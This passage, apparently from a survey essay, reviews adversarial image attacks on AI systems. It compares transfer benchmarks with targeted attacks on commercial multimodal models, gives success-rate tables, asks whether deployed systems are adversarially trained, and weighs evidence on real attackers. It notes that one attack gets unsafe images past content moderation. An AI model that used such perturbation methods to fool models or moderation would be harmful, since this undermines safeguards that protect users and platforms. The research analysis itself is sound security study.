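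The rankings agree partly because some attacks use more computation than others. The three weakest attacks on the multimodal models, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and GI-FGSM, are also the three that do not sample extra gradients at each step. Among the other six, the rank correlation between the Inception networks and the multimodal models is still 0.94, so computation does not fully explain the agreement. All nine attacks belong to one family, so the test supports using a benchmark to choose among similar attacks, but not, for example, to rank a generator attack against a gradient attack.

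### Targeted attacks on commercial multimodal models

Recent attacks on multimodal models mostly have a harder goal, which is to make the model describe a source picture as if it were a target picture that the attacker chose. The attacker alters the source picture until surrogate models, usually image encoders such as CLIP's, represent it much as they represent the target picture.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested several such attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 pairs of source and target images, with sources from the NIPS 2017 contest, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The paper's own attack, VISTA, uses the answers of a separate, public multimodal model to decide which parts of the image to alter.

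To judge success, they had the victim model describe the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of 0.3 or more, on a scale up to 1, counted as a success. People who checked 300 of these judgements agreed with 93.7% of them. The table shows some of the success rates in percent. The last column is the average over five multimodal models that anyone can download.

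| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (strongest surrogate on public models) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33.0 |
| AnyAttack | 5 | 31 | 8 | 27.2 |
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 | 54.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 | 57.8 |
| VISTA, without queries to the victim | 93 | 81 | 64 | 69.4 |

An attack's success rate on the public models poorly predicts its success rate on deployed systems. M-Attack fooled the public models 54.8% of the time, but it fooled GPT-5 on 96 of the 100 pairs and Claude on nine. The ranking of attacks does not always hold either. AttackVLM beat AnyAttack on the public models, but on Gemini it succeeded on only one pair, compared with 31 for AnyAttack. With 100 pairs, smaller differences, such as those between the three strongest attacks on GPT-5, could be due to chance.

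Success rates here also depend on how success is defined. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also chose three keywords for each target picture and checked how many of them appeared in the victim model's description. On GPT-5, VISTA's descriptions matched at least one keyword in 88% of cases but all three in 19%. FOA-Attack did best by the stricter measure, with 30%. An attack counted as successful in this test often makes the model describe something like the target, without most of its details.

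Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested attacks on ten commercial models. Their own attack, which uses several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last, succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. With the same three surrogates, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and FOA-Attack 44.0%. M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6, so OpenAI's model appears more resistant here. The other study found the opposite by a wide margin. The two studies used different surrogates and model versions, which may explain the conflict. A single published rate is weak evidence of how resistant a provider's models are in general.

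Results also go out of date quickly. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the SGA attack, which alters both a picture and its caption, succeeded 69.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and 32.9% against GPT-5 Nano. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists success rates from a 2023 study that range from 22% on Google's Bard to 86% on Baidu's ERNIE.

These studies attack multimodal models, so their results cannot be compared directly with scores on robust classifiers or ImageNet transformers. But anyone relying on the usual benchmark would probably have expected targeted attacks to fail. In tests by Niu and colleagues, targeted MI-FGSM from three surrogates had a success rate of 0.0% on the ensemble-trained Inception networks and 0.1% on PiT-B. Even GGS stayed below 11% on the Inception networks and below 20% on PiT-B.

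Two differences help explain why targeted attacks do so much better on commercial multimodal models. The newer attacks use surrogates that probably resemble the image-processing part of the victim more closely than an ImageNet classifier does. These attacks also need only a rough resemblance to the target, which is easier to achieve than one exact label out of 1,000. The benchmark rate was accurate for the attacks and surrogates tested, but it was a poor guide to what attackers could do with other surrogates.

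### Whether deployed systems are adversarially trained

An attack's high score on robust networks matters most if operators deploy such networks. There is little direct evidence of whether they do, because companies seldom publish how they train their models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their machine learning models. The survey is old and covers protection in general, but it gives little reason to think that adversarial training was common. Adversarial training also requires more computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which gives operators a reason to avoid it.

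The attack results also suggest that the labelling services lack strong adversarial training. In the *RobustBlack* experiments, MI-FGSM from a standard surrogate changed the robust ResNet-50's answers on 10.5% of the pictures at a budget of 16/255. At the same budget, MI-FGSM overturned at least 48% of the labelling services' correct answers. The surrogates may have differed, but such a simple attack should not succeed this often against a service with strong adversarial training.

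The evidence is less clear for multimodal models. MI-FGSM overturned few of their answers, as it does with robust networks, but differences from the surrogates in size, training data and design could also explain this. The targeted attacks are more informative because they used surrogates without adversarial training and still fooled some commercial models more than 80% of the time. Attacks from such surrogates usually do badly against robust models, so these commercial models are probably not adversarially trained to resist perturbations of this size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted M-Attack and FOA-Attack in one study, which could indicate some defence, but VISTA fooled it 64% of the time without sending it any queries. None of this rules out training against smaller perturbations, such as 4/255.

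If most deployed systems are not adversarially trained, an attack's success on standard transformers is a better indication of the present threat than its success on robust networks. Results on robust networks then show how well the attack would work if operators adopted the best-known defence.

### What real attackers do

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone outside research uses such attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

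Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which in July 2022 was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. They examined these pages by hand and found that the vast majority simply differed from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that people had known for decades.

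This evidence is useful, but the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial example could make the detector confidently accept a page, and such a page would not have reached the experts. The incident database likewise includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported. The accompanying slides end with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

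Their account of Facebook's spam detection shows why an attack's success rate on a single model can be a poor predictor of its success against a whole system. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the deep learning model at the end. The result is delayed and reflects several layers, so an attacker cannot easily tell which layer stopped an attempt. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, similarly notes that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

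The resources an attack requires also matter, and researchers usually measure them by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more of its team's time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

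Work in other fields has reached similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders cannot see or query the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) allows for attackers who try random changes and keep the best ones. Mao's experiment with random noise suggests that random changes can also work on images, at least for an attacker who doesn't mind visible noise.

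Attackers who produce phishing pages, spam or malicious network traffic can usually change almost anything as long as the result still works, so they have little use for a perturbation budget. A small, hidden change to a picture, by contrast, can be worth the effort, but only if a person will also look at the picture or its content must be kept. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found some in which researchers had fooled a production system, but it was unclear who would want to do so in practice.

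Content moderation is one case where attackers have an obvious motive, because they want to post forbidden pictures that people can still recognise. Nie and colleagues report that their attack gets unsafe images past moderation. This shows that such an attack is possible, but people may not bother with it if cropping, blurring or opening a new account works just as well.
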